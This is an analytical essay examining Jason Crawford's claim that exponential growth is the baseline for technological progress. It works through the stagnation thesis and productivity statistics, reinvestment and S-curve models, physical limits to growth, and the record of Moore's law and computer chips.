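# Is exponential growth the baseline for technological progress?

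## Growth curves, baselines and the claim that progress has slowed

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people can make and do, such as more output from an hour of work, more grain from a field, or more computation from a chip. Economists and historians often call a period of progress slow or fast relative to a baseline, the path that an observer expects by default. In the essay *Exponential growth is the baseline*, Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, asks what people measure "stagnation" against and argues for a standard of "no less than exponential growth". Other writers find that productivity grows linearly, that whole sectors have stalled, or that growth over millennia has been faster than exponential.

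Baselines have two uses. Historians use them as a standard for judging the past, such as whether the 1980s were a poor decade. Forecasters use them as a default prediction, which they change only for a reason. The two uses are easy to confuse, but an argument for one may not support the other. A growth rate that a country once sustained for fifty years is a reasonable standard because it was evidently possible, but it is a bad default prediction if the conditions behind it have gone. The average of the last twenty years may be a good forecast for the next five, but it is useless for judging those twenty years because it would compare them with themselves.

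### Four shapes of growth

Additive, or linear, growth adds a constant amount per period, so its percentage rate falls as the total rises. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage per period, so it plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near a ceiling.

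Here is how a quantity that starts at 1 fares on each path, if all four begin by growing at 2% a year:

| Year | Additive | S-curve (ceiling of 5) | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.100 | 1.104 | 1.105 | 1.108 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.72 | 3.49 |
| 150 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 20.1 | 191 |

The exponential column assumes continuous compounding, and in the last column the growth rate rises linearly from 2% to 5% over the 150 years. After five years the paths are too close to distinguish with ordinary data, but after 150 they are far apart. The additive column can mislead anyone who looks only at percentages. Its growth rate falls to 1% by year 50 and 0.5% by year 150, which sounds like a severe slowdown, even though the quantity gains exactly 0.02 every year.

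For the exponential and the straight line, a little algebra gives the gap exactly. Write *x* for the growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. Starting from 1, the exponential reaches *e*^*x*, and a straight line with the same initial slope reaches 1 + *x*. The gap between them, in units of the starting value, is therefore

*e*^*x* − 1 − *x*.

When *x* is small, this gap is close to *x*²/2. It is about 0.005 at *x* = 0.1, 0.72 at *x* = 1, and 16 at *x* = 3. A quantity growing at 2% a year takes five years to reach *x* = 0.1 and fifty to reach *x* = 1. A technology that doubles every two years passes *x* = 1 in under three years and *x* = 3 in under nine.

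So the choice of curve hardly matters for slow trends over short periods, but it matters more than anything else for fast ones. For slow trends, the gap between the line and the exponential can be smaller than the error in the data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in November, revised growth in output per hour upward by 0.2 of a percentage point for both 2024 and 2025. Together, the two revisions equal most of the five-year gap.

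### What total factor productivity measures

Most of the argument about slow progress rests on two statistics. The simpler one is labour productivity, which is real output per hour worked. It can rise because technology improves, but also because workers have more machines or schooling.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to exclude those other causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook describes the method, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow. Output is treated as *A* × *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the state of technology. The growth of *A* is the growth of output minus the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. In 2025, for example, output in the US private business sector grew by 2.6% and combined inputs by 1.7%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put TFP growth at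 0.8%, with the discrepancy due to rounding.

TFP is a residual, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. It includes the effects of technology, but also of anything else that raises output, such as better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses. The calculation assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale. Economists use TFP as a proxy for technology because they have no better measure for a whole economy.

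### Progress studies and the stagnation thesis

Much of the debate over baselines takes place within progress studies, a movement that began with a July 2019 essay in *The Atlantic* by Patrick Collison, of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. They defined progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. In the excerpt that Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution, *We need a new science of progress* (2019), they complained that scholars study progress only in fragments, and proposed a dedicated field. Many academics were indignant and pointed to the vast amount of existing research on the same questions (Coyle 2019).

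The essay was followed by more of a movement than a discipline. Collison's list of responses includes a new magazine, *Works in Progress*, and several newsletters. Crawford prefers the term "progress community", and described that community in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange with Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk*. The community's members range from libertarian advocates of growth to left-leaning "supply-side progressives", along with campaigners for more housing and reformers of research institutions. Some came to it through history and others because they wanted to defend Enlightenment values. Crawford also gives as a motive the belief that progress has slowed over roughly the last fifty years.

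That belief, known as the stagnation thesis, is that progress in rich countries has been slower since about 1970 than in the century before. Its best-known proponents are Cowen, the investor Peter Thiel and the economist Robert Gordon. Crawford quotes all three in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book that The Roots of Progress published in instalments. Cowen wrote in *The Great Stagnation* that, apart from the internet, material life is not so different from 1953, since people still drive cars, use refrigerators and turn on the lights. Thiel says there has been plenty of innovation in the world of bits but much less in the world of atoms, meaning travel, energy and medicine.

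Gordon supplies the numbers. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), a summary of the book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon gives these rates for US output per hour:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.5% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% |

More schooling and more capital per hour contributed about the same in all three periods, so Gordon attributes all of the mid-century surge to TFP. In the figures Crawford takes from the book, TFP grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970. It has grown by nearer 0.5% a year since, apart from a partial revival between 1994 and 2004. In a later breakdown by Gordon (2018), output per hour grew by 1.75% a year from 1970 to 2006 and only 0.97% from 2006 to 2016.

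Gordon thinks progress has slowed because some inventions matter more than others. Electricity and the internal combustion engine arrived close together in the late nineteenth century, and with running water, antibiotics and the telephone they changed nearly every part of life. Digital inventions since 1960 have been impressive, but Gordon thinks they mostly improved entertainment, communication and the handling of information. Office work changed greatly between 1970 and 2005 but has changed little since.

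The figures are not in much doubt. What they show depends heavily on the baseline. Set output per hour in 1920 at 1, and Gordon's rates put it at about 4.0 in 1970 and 8.1 in 2014. Had the 2.82% rate continued, it would have reached about 13.7, so on an exponential yardstick the United States of 2014 fell 40% short. Now take an additive yardstick, and extend the average yearly gain of 1920–1970 in a straight line. That line reaches only 6.7, and the country beat it by more than a fifth. (A steeper line, drawn at the pace output per hour had reached by 1970 itself, gives a shortfall of roughly a tenth.)

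Even when progress is measured in percentages, whether growth looks slow depends on the comparison period. Growth of 1.62% is slow next to 1920–1970 and slightly fast next to 1890–1920. In Gordon's account, growth was close to zero for millennia until 1770, slow for the next century, remarkably fast during the unique century from 1870 to 1970, and slower again since. To conclude from this that something has gone wrong since 1970, one must also assume that we should have expected the fast century, or at least its growth rate, to continue. Gordon's history gives little support for that assumption. It is also disputed whether TFP in particular ever grew at a constant percentage rate.

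### Whether the statistics miss recent gains

The most common objection to the stagnation thesis is that the slowdown is partly a measurement error. GDP counts goods at their market price, and Wikipedia and web search are free to use. When a family replaces a paid encyclopedia with a free one, GDP falls even though the family is better off. Statisticians may also miss improvements in quality, which would lead them to overstate inflation and therefore understate growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee, Joel Mokyr and Martin Feldstein, among others, have made versions of this argument.

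In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), the economist Chad Syverson tested whether mismeasurement could explain the slowdown after 2004, when growth in US output per hour fell from 2.8% a year to 1.3%. He first calculated that, for this explanation to hold, official statistics would have to be missing about $2.7 trillion of output a year by 2015, or $8,400 for every American. Smartphones, social networks and the like would need to have delivered that much benefit on top of whatever unmeasured benefits people already enjoyed in 2004.

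Researchers had already estimated the value of internet access from what people pay for broadband. Among the estimates Syverson reviewed for existing services, the highest was $132 billion when updated to 2015. A more generous method, which values the time people spend online at their wage, gives $842 billion, still less than a third of the missing output. Syverson also found that the real output of the industries that make and run digital technology grew by about $545 billion over the period. For the objection to hold, the unrecorded benefit would have to be five times that.

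Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data. If free digital goods were hiding the gains, the measured slowdown should be worst where people use or make the most digital technology, and Syverson found no such relation. Measured national income had exceeded measured output since 2004, as it would if firms were paying workers to make things and then giving them away. But that gap first appeared in 1998, while productivity was still growing fast, and it came from profits rather than wages. Syverson does not regard any one of these tests as decisive, but together they make it hard to believe that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown. Cowen, in a column on the Mercatus Center site, took them as better evidence than the anecdotes that had filled the debate until then.

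None of this addresses the earlier and larger break around 1970. For that break, Gordon argues that GDP missed even more before 1970 than after. It left out most of the value of clean running water, indoor bathrooms, and a fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950. The consumer price index did not cover cars until 1936. If he is right, correcting GDP in full would make the slowdown look worse. I found no comparable totals for the two eras' unmeasured gains in Gordon's account, so his reply is weaker than Syverson's, but it does mean we can't assume that errors in GDP exaggerate the slowdown.

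### Gordon's forecast and the years since

The three proponents disagree about whether the stagnation will last. Around the time of the book, Cowen predicted that it would end within twenty years. Thiel tends to blame a culture that has grown averse to risk and hostile to technology, which people could in principle change. Gordon expects the slow pace to continue.

Gordon judges past growth against the fast growth of 1920–1970, but his forecast for 2015–2040 starts from a separate "baseline reference point" of 1.38% a year. This is the average since 1970 excluding the years 1994–2004, whose growth he considers unlikely to recur. He then subtracts 0.18 of a percentage point for the slower spread of education, which leaves 1.20%. At that rate output per hour rises by 35% in twenty-five years, whereas at the 1920–1970 rate of 2.82% it doubles.

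Gordon's forecast looks too low so far. US output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. These figures cover only nonfarm businesses, and growth tends to be somewhat slower in the whole economy, which Gordon's figures cover, but this difference is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the current trend at 2.5% and compares it with the boom of 1997–2005.

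Growth of 2.2% a year in output per hour only matches the average since 1947, and it is below the 2.7% that Syverson gives for 1947–1973. TFP has recovered less. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity, output, and inputs* table, it grew by 0.9% a year from 2019 to 2024, up from 0.6% in 2007–2019 but below the 1.3% of 2000–2007. Growth in output per hour rose by 0.6 of a percentage point between 2007–2019 and 2019–2024, so only about half of the revival came from TFP, the part of growth that economists read as technology.

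## Jason Crawford's argument for an exponential baseline

Crawford published *Exponential growth is the baseline* in February 2021; LessWrong's *Progress Studies* index dates it 22 February. In his newsletter's *Sitemap*, it appears between two posts about stagnation. A month earlier he had explained why he had come around to the stagnation thesis, and this essay supplies the standard of comparison his new view required.

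Crawford argues that exponential trends have often lasted a long time, and that a simple process of reinvestment would produce them. Individual technologies level off, but he thinks together they can keep a whole economy growing exponentially. He believes physical limits exist but are too far away to matter today.

His historical examples include Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and the Henry Adams curve, the long exponential rise in energy use per person. He also points to transport speeds, the energy density of batteries and the accuracy of clocks. These examples show that long exponential trends can happen, but not that they are normal, because Crawford picked technologies that had grown and did not count the ones that hadn't. Energy use per person, one of his own examples, also flattened around 1970 after a couple of centuries of growth.

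Crawford adds that a 1% rise in GDP is more meaningful than a $200 billion rise. That is true if growth is exponential, but it can't help show that growth is exponential.

### The reinvestment model

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Jason Crawford argues in his Roots of Progress essay that an economy can do this by investing a constant share of its resources in growth and getting a constant return. In his example, the share is 10%, and each unit invested returns 1.3 units. An economy of 100 units sets aside 10 and gets back 13, which leaves it with 103. The next year it sets aside 10.3, gets back 13.39 and ends with 106.09. Growth stays at 3% a year as long as the share and the return stay constant.

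The AK model in economics is a close equivalent, in which output is a constant *A* multiplied by the capital stock *K*. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the simplest version, where doubling capital always doubles output.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a constant return, which is the point in dispute. Suppose instead that the net return starts at 30% and falls in inverse proportion to the size of the economy. When the economy is at 200 units, people invest 20, earn 15% and gain 3. At 400 units, they invest 40, earn 7.5% and again gain 3. Growth is now additive, even though people invest the same share as before.

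There are many possibilities in between. Let the return change in proportion to *Y*^−*φ*, where *Y* is the size of the economy relative to its starting point, and let growth begin at a rate *g*. Then after *t* years

*Y* = (1 + *φgt*)^(1/*φ*),

which approaches the exponential *e*^*gt* as *φ* approaches zero. With growth that begins at 3% a year, a century makes this much difference:

| Each time the economy doubles, the return... | Size after 100 years |
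|---|---|
| rises by 10% | 48 |
| stays the same | 20 |
| falls by 10% | 12 |
| halves | 4 |

So growth is exponential only if the return stays constant. A drift in the return that would be hard to notice over a decade or two would cut the century's final output by two-fifths or more than double it, depending on the direction of the drift.

There is no reason to expect the return on ordinary capital to stay constant. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, a later chapter of his book, Crawford himself describes the problem, which Solow identified. A worker with ten machine tools can use only one at a time, so adding more machines per worker brings smaller and smaller returns unless the machines get better. A constant return on investment therefore requires continuing technological progress, which is what the model was supposed to explain.

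Investment in research may escape this problem. The economist Paul Romer pointed out that ideas are "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A country that doubles its workers and machines doubles its output, and if it also doubles the power of its technology, output more than doubles. This raises the return on investment, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which Crawford accepts, lowers it. Growth is exponential only if the two effects cancel, and nothing in the reinvestment model makes them do so. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that TFP has grown linearly.

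### Adding up S-curves

Crawford agrees that a single technology usually follows an S-curve, and that only the early part looks exponential. But he writes that all the S-curves across an economy can add up to an exponential. Their sum can also be a straight line.

In this example, an economy starts at 10 units, and every 20 years one new technology runs through its S-curve and adds another 10 units before it levels off. The second column below gives the total. The other two show what new technology would have to add in each period for the economy to double every 20 years instead.

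| Year | Total with equal S-curves | Addition needed to double | Total if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 80 | 50 | 80 | 160 |
| 100 | 60 | 160 | 320 |

Equal S-curves at equal intervals add up to a straight line with some ripples, so growth falls from an average of 3.5% a year in the first period to 0.9% in the fifth. Farming may have followed a similar pattern. *Must Growth Doom the Planet?*, a New Atlantis review of a book by the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, says that successive S-curves in agricultural productivity look linear from a distance over most of the last 10,000 years.

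Growth could be exponential because each new technology is twice as large as the one before, so that the fifth adds 160 units. Technologies could instead stay the same size and arrive faster, with one in the first 20 years and sixteen in the fifth 20-year period. Or each could double whatever already exists when it arrives, rather than adding a fixed amount.

Multiplication seems the most natural of these. An improvement in electric motors helps every factory that uses them, so it is worth more in an economy with more factories. David Weil, an economist at Brown University, made a similar point against Philippon in the news column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*. He argued that if one person's invention makes everyone 5% more productive, the next inventor starts work in a better lab.

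But most inventions multiply productivity in only part of the economy. If people spend 2% of their income on lighting and keep buying the same amount of light, halving its cost saves them 1% of their income, and halving it again saves only 0.5%. A technology can therefore keep improving at a steady exponential rate while adding less and less to the economy. General-purpose technologies such as electricity are the main exception, and Crawford's argument depends on new ones continuing to appear.

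There is also some reason to think that technologies will arrive faster. New inventions often combine old ones, as a car headlight combines a car and a light bulb, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model on this, which the investment firm Baillie Gifford describes in *Infinite progress* (2022). In the model, there are soon more possible ideas than resources to develop them, so resources become the limit. Those resources grow with the economy, and progress settles into exponential growth. I think this is the best mechanism proposed for Crawford's claim, but if each new idea takes more resources to develop than the last, growing resources may not produce a growing number of ideas.

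The case for ever larger technologies is weaker. Gordon says that the great inventions of 1870–1970 "could only happen once". Crawford replies that this is true of every invention, and that new fields such as computing and mRNA keep opening up. He is right that Gordon's phrase proves little. But new fields can keep opening up forever without each being bigger than the last, in which case the total grows linearly.

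### Saturation and physical limits

The most general objection to Crawford comes from Smil's *Growth: From Microorganisms to Megacities* (2019). Smil collects growth curves for crops, animals, ships, cities and much else, and concludes that all growth ends, and that fast growth ends sooner. While growth is still under way, people can't tell an exponential from the lower half of an S-curve. Smil wants societies to limit economic growth on a planetary scale before natural limits force them to.

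Crawford concedes that exponential growth can't last forever, but he argues that limits look close only to people who consider only current technology, and that inventors have been breaking such limits for hundreds of years. Oil production, for example, seemed to peak in the 1970s, but horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing later started a new growth curve on top of the old one. In a 2022 talk, *Can growth continue?*, Crawford went further and argued that there are no natural resources at all, since technology is what makes a material useful. He also borrowed Romer's point that the number of possible molecules or DNA sequences is astronomical. We're therefore unlikely to run out of things to try, though this doesn't show how much research it takes to find the good ones.

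The New Atlantis's reviewer is also unpersuaded by Smil, who gives no specific limit that growth is about to hit. The reviewer notes that growth in rich countries has been slowing for decades anyway, and attributes this to simple mathematics, since a richer economy must gain more each year to keep the same growth rate. But this explains a slowdown only if the yearly gains grow more slowly than the economy, so the reviewer has assumed something close to additive growth.

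Crawford names the speed of light, the expansion of the universe and its heat death as ultimate limits. One reader replied that the speed of light becomes a problem much earlier than this suggests, because resources in other solar systems are too far away to relieve shortages at home. Geometry supports the reader, because if people spread out from Earth in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time. That volume is growing by 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a millennium, so anything growing at a constant percentage rate eventually outgrows it.

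The physicist Tom Murphy calculated how soon energy use would reach physical limits if it grew by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold per century. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, by Magnus Vinding, reports his results. Solar panels would have to cover all of Earth's land in less than 350 years, and the oceans too by year 400. Energy use would match the entire output of the Sun in about 1,350 years and of the galaxy in about 2,500. The last figure is impossible because the galaxy is some 100,000 light-years across, too far to cross in that time even at the speed of light.

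A commenter on *This can't go on*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, counted 7,594 stars that people could reach in 150 years at the speed of light. Suppose stars are about equally common farther out, and people set off once they are using all of the Sun's energy. If energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, it would take all the energy of every star within reach after roughly another 600 years, so distant galaxies wouldn't help sustain that growth. But this limit is still nearly two thousand years away, so it is irrelevant to whether the 1980s were a poor decade or what the economy will look like in 2050.

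Crawford's claim that the limits to growth are practically infinite is much easier to defend for growth of 2% a year than for 30%, a rate that some forecasters treat as the threshold for "explosive" growth. At 30%, energy use would grow as much in about 31 years as it does in Murphy's 350, and would reach the Sun's full output in under 120. Vinding also cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that doubling computer performance every two years would reach the theoretical limits in about 250 years. The value of output could continue to rise after energy use stopped growing, if people kept finding ways to get more from each unit of energy.

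The LessWrong post *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* accepts that growth so far is tiny compared with what is physically possible. But it argues, I think rightly, that forecasters should include in every model of growth the inputs it depends on and how fast they are running out. For the next few decades, the inputs that matter are more likely to be researchers and money than stars.

### What "no less than" means

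Crawford's baseline is "no less than" exponential. Read strictly, this means that the percentage rate of growth may rise but should never fall. He mentions in the essay that curves spanning the periods before and after industrialization are super-exponential, but leaves open whether we should expect that to continue. In April 2022, in *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, he called long-run growth "probably even super-exponential", and in his recent book he treats acceleration as the long-run pattern.

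However, the essay does not give a growth rate. Steady growth is exponential whether it is 1% or 3% a year, so even the slower growth since 1970 could meet Crawford's baseline if it stayed steady. An exponential baseline alone is no reason to prefer the faster rate from before 1970.

Crawford's wording suggests that he means the baseline as both a standard for judging progress and a forecast, since he looks for a standard by asking what we should "expect". But he doesn't seem to trust it as a forecast. Later in the essay he finds it "deeply worrying" that world population may level off at around eleven billion by 2100, because fewer additional people means fewer additional researchers. In his book he describes a model by the economist Chad Jones in which this would bring growth down towards zero, unless something such as AI takes over producing ideas. If exponential growth were what we should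 predict by default, a flat population would not threaten it much.

The essay supports the forecast that growth will stay exponential if people keep reinvesting and the return holds up. It also supports using past growth rates as a benchmark. But if the return on new ideas had already fallen by 1970, a country could have reinvested as much as ever since then and still grown more slowly than the baseline.

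## Computer chips

Moore's law is the steepest of Crawford's examples, so it should be the strongest case for treating exponential growth as normal. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, the tiny switches that do a computer's arithmetic and hold its data. The most advanced commercial processor of 1971 had about two thousand transistors. Today's have more than a hundred billion, so the number has doubled about every two years for over half a century.

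### Moore's two predictions

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, research director of the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. More components share the cost of the same silicon and packaging, but they also make it more likely that a defect ruins the chip, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cheapest number was about 50 and had roughly doubled every year. He predicted that this growth would continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall by 90% in five years.

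This forecast was bold because Moore's graph had only five data points, by EEJournal's count. He later said he had "blindly extrapolated" the trend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and the number of components per chip had grown roughly as he had predicted. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he worked out where the growth since 1959 had come from. He now counted components on the most complex chips available, rather than on those with the cheapest components.

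| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5 |
| Better use of the space ("cleverness") | about 100-fold | 6.7 |
| All three together | about 65,000-fold | 16 |

Moore thought chips could keep getting larger and their lines finer at the same pace. But designers had nearly run out of wasted space to fill, and he doubted that cleverer design could give more than another fourfold increase. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

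The two-year doubling began as a forecast that growth would slow. Growth fell from 100% a year to about 41%, which does not meet a strict reading of Crawford's standard but fits a looser one, in which growth may settle at a lower rate and then stay there.

### The record since 1971

The table below compares leading processors from different decades. Density is the number of transistors per square millimetre.

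| Period | Processors compared | Transistors | Count doubled every | Density doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | Intel 4004, Intel 80486 | 2,250 to 1.2 million | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 1989–2000 | Intel 80486, Pentium 4 | 1.2 million to 42 million | 2.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 2000–2010 | Pentium 4, six-core Core i7 | 42 million to 1.2 billion | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 2010–2020 | six-core Core i7, Apple M1 | 1.2 billion to 16 billion | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
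| 2020–2023 | Apple A14, Apple A17 | 11.8 billion to 19 billion | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |

Other choices of processor would change these figures somewhat, but the two-year doubling of transistor counts held for about forty years. Until 1989, larger chips accounted for more than two-fifths of the doublings, as the area of a processor grew from 12 to 173 square millimetres. After that, nearly all of the growth came from packing transistors more densely.

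The last row looks like a real slowdown. Three years of one company's phone chips is weak evidence, but the comparison is fair because Apple uses the newest manufacturing processes and the density of the same line of chips doubled every 1.9 years between 2013 and 2020.

Manufacturers have kept the number of transistors per processor rising by joining pieces of silicon. NVIDIA builds Rubin, its flagship AI processor of 2026, from two main pieces, each about as large as the machines that print circuits can handle in one exposure. Together they have 336 billion transistors. NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, had 15 billion on one piece. The count per processor has doubled every 2.2 years, but the count per piece of silicon has taken at least 2.9 years to double.

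### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

Transistors give off heat when they switch. If engineers had only packed more of them into the same space, chips would eventually have melted, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out. The way around this came from Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), they proposed to shrink every dimension of a transistor by some factor *κ* and to cut its voltage by the same factor. Several things then follow:

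- Each transistor takes up 1/*κ*² of the area, so *κ*² times as many fit on the chip.
- Each can switch *κ* times as fast.
- The energy for each switch depends on capacitance, which falls by *κ*, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by *κ*². Together they cut the energy by *κ*³.

Heat per unit of area is multiplied by *κ*² × *κ* ÷ *κ*³, which equals 1. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of *κ* from one generation to the next. At that value, each generation fits twice as many transistors in the same area and runs them 40% faster, with no extra heat.

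Designers raised clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes per second) even faster than this by splitting each instruction into shorter steps. A clock cycle lasted 60–90 basic gate delays in the late 1980s but only 12–25 by 2003–2004. Intel's 80486 ran at 25 megahertz in 1989, and its Pentium 4 at 1.5 gigahertz in 2000. The performance of a single processor grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years.

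But voltages couldn't keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and the leak grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. Thresholds began at around 800 millivolts, so the leak was negligible for decades. By the early 2000s it was large enough to matter, and engineers almost stopped lowering voltages. Dennard and colleagues had warned in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour does not scale at room temperature.

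With the voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor cuts its switching energy by a factor of *κ* instead of *κ*³. Processors were also approaching 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling. Clock speeds reached a practical limit of around 4 gigahertz in about 2006 and have risen little since. If they had kept doubling every two years from 2000, today's processors would run at more than 10,000 gigahertz. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which speeds up only work that software can divide among them.

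The Shape of Code calls Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law. That may be true of the first three decades, but transistor counts kept rising for two more decades after Dennard scaling broke down. Designers held clock speeds steady and found ways to remove more heat. A single AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and NVIDIA cools its newest racks with liquid.

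### What it took to keep the doubling going

Moore's forecast became the industry's target. EEJournal even claims that his article dictated the course of the semiconductor business for fifty years. Chipmakers drew up a shared roadmap projecting the features of future generations of chips, so that they and their suppliers could work towards the same dates. A firm falling behind schedule had a strong reason to spend more. The curve is smooth partly because the industry planned it, so its smoothness is weaker evidence than it seems of how technology develops when nobody is aiming at a particular rate.

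In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. They divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year, rather than measuring the growth each year. With continuous compounding, that rate doubles the count every two years. Research productivity, the growth achieved per researcher, therefore fell by the same factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If Moore's law has slowed, productivity fell by more.

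The 18-fold figure is uncertain because firms such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to processors. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research budget was relevant. Depending on the method, they found an increase of between 8-fold, which is still large, and 26-fold. Intel's own research rose 347-fold, but Intel was a start-up in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research that year. Research by early firms that later disappeared is easy to miss, and leaving it out would exaggerate the increase, but Bloom and colleagues included several of these firms.

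If each doubling is harder than the last because engineers have already used the easier ideas, chips would have improved much more slowly with a constant number of researchers. Research increased 18-fold over 21 or 22 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. At the 1971 level of research, the industry would have managed only about ten doublings by 2014. Transistor counts would have risen a thousandfold instead of three-millionfold, and the next doubling would have taken about eight years. The growth rate would have dropped by about an eighth with each doubling, as in the reinvestment model with slowly falling returns, so growth wouldn't have been exponential.

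The industry could afford all this research because better chips opened new markets in offices, homes, phones and now data centres. That is close to the reinvestment Crawford describes, except that research investment had to grow by nearly 7% a year to offset falling returns. Few industries have markets that grow fast enough to pay for such increases, and no industry can increase its share of the world's researchers forever.

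### Progress depends on the measure

Transistors are a means to an end, and people buy chips for the computation they do. Here is how some other measures have fared:

| Measure | Trend |
|---|---|
| Clock speed | doubled about every two years in the 1990s, nearly flat since the mid-2000s |
| Price per transistor, NVIDIA's flagship AI chips | about the same in 2022 as in 2016 |
| Computation per watt, AI chips | up about 40% a year, a doubling every 2.1 years |
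| Computation per dollar, AI chips | doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and every 1.7 years since 2023 |

Moore's original article focused on cost per component, which fell steeply for decades. By 1975 the cost of each electronic function had already dropped several thousandfold. But buyers of recent AI chips have not been getting more transistors for their money. Epoch AI gives launch prices of $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for its successor the H100 in 2022. The price rose sixfold while the number of transistors rose about fivefold, from 15 billion to 80 billion. These prices include memory and NVIDIA's large profits, so the cost of manufacturing a transistor may still have fallen.

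They were getting far more computation. The H100 does 17 times as much per dollar as the P100, and so about a hundred times as much in total, with only five times the transistors. Much of the difference comes from circuits specialised for the arithmetic that AI needs, and from using shorter numbers. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. The numbers can't get much shorter, so this resembles the "cleverness" that Moore saw running out in 1975. But progress doesn't depend entirely on shortening them, since Epoch AI finds that performance with 16-bit numbers has also grown by 36% a year.

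The energy figure comes from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Because voltages have stopped falling, smaller transistors alone would improve efficiency by only about 19% a year, even if density still doubled every two years. So roughly half of the gain must have come from better design.

Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI adjusted for numerical precision, so the gain doesn't come from chips computing with shorter numbers. But three years with one large jump are weak evidence that the long-run trend has sped up.

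How fast hard disks improved also depends on the measure. Their density rose from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1957 to a trillion in 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*. That is the same doubling every two years, although hard disks don't store data in transistors. Their speed improved much more slowly, because it depends on a spinning disk and a moving arm.

### Computing before the integrated circuit

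The National Research Council traces electric computers from the mechanical relays of the 1940s to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors by the 1960s and to integrated circuits within another decade. Each change made computing cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. This history is good evidence for Crawford's idea that new technologies can extend a trend after old ones level off. It also suggests that Moore's law is part of a longer trend.

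The inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued that this longer trend is faster than exponential. In a 2001 essay, he estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. The economist William Nordhaus, in a 2007 history of computing performance, instead found a sharp break around the Second World War. A single curve drawn through a period of slow growth and then one of fast growth will suggest steady acceleration, even if growth was exponential within each period.

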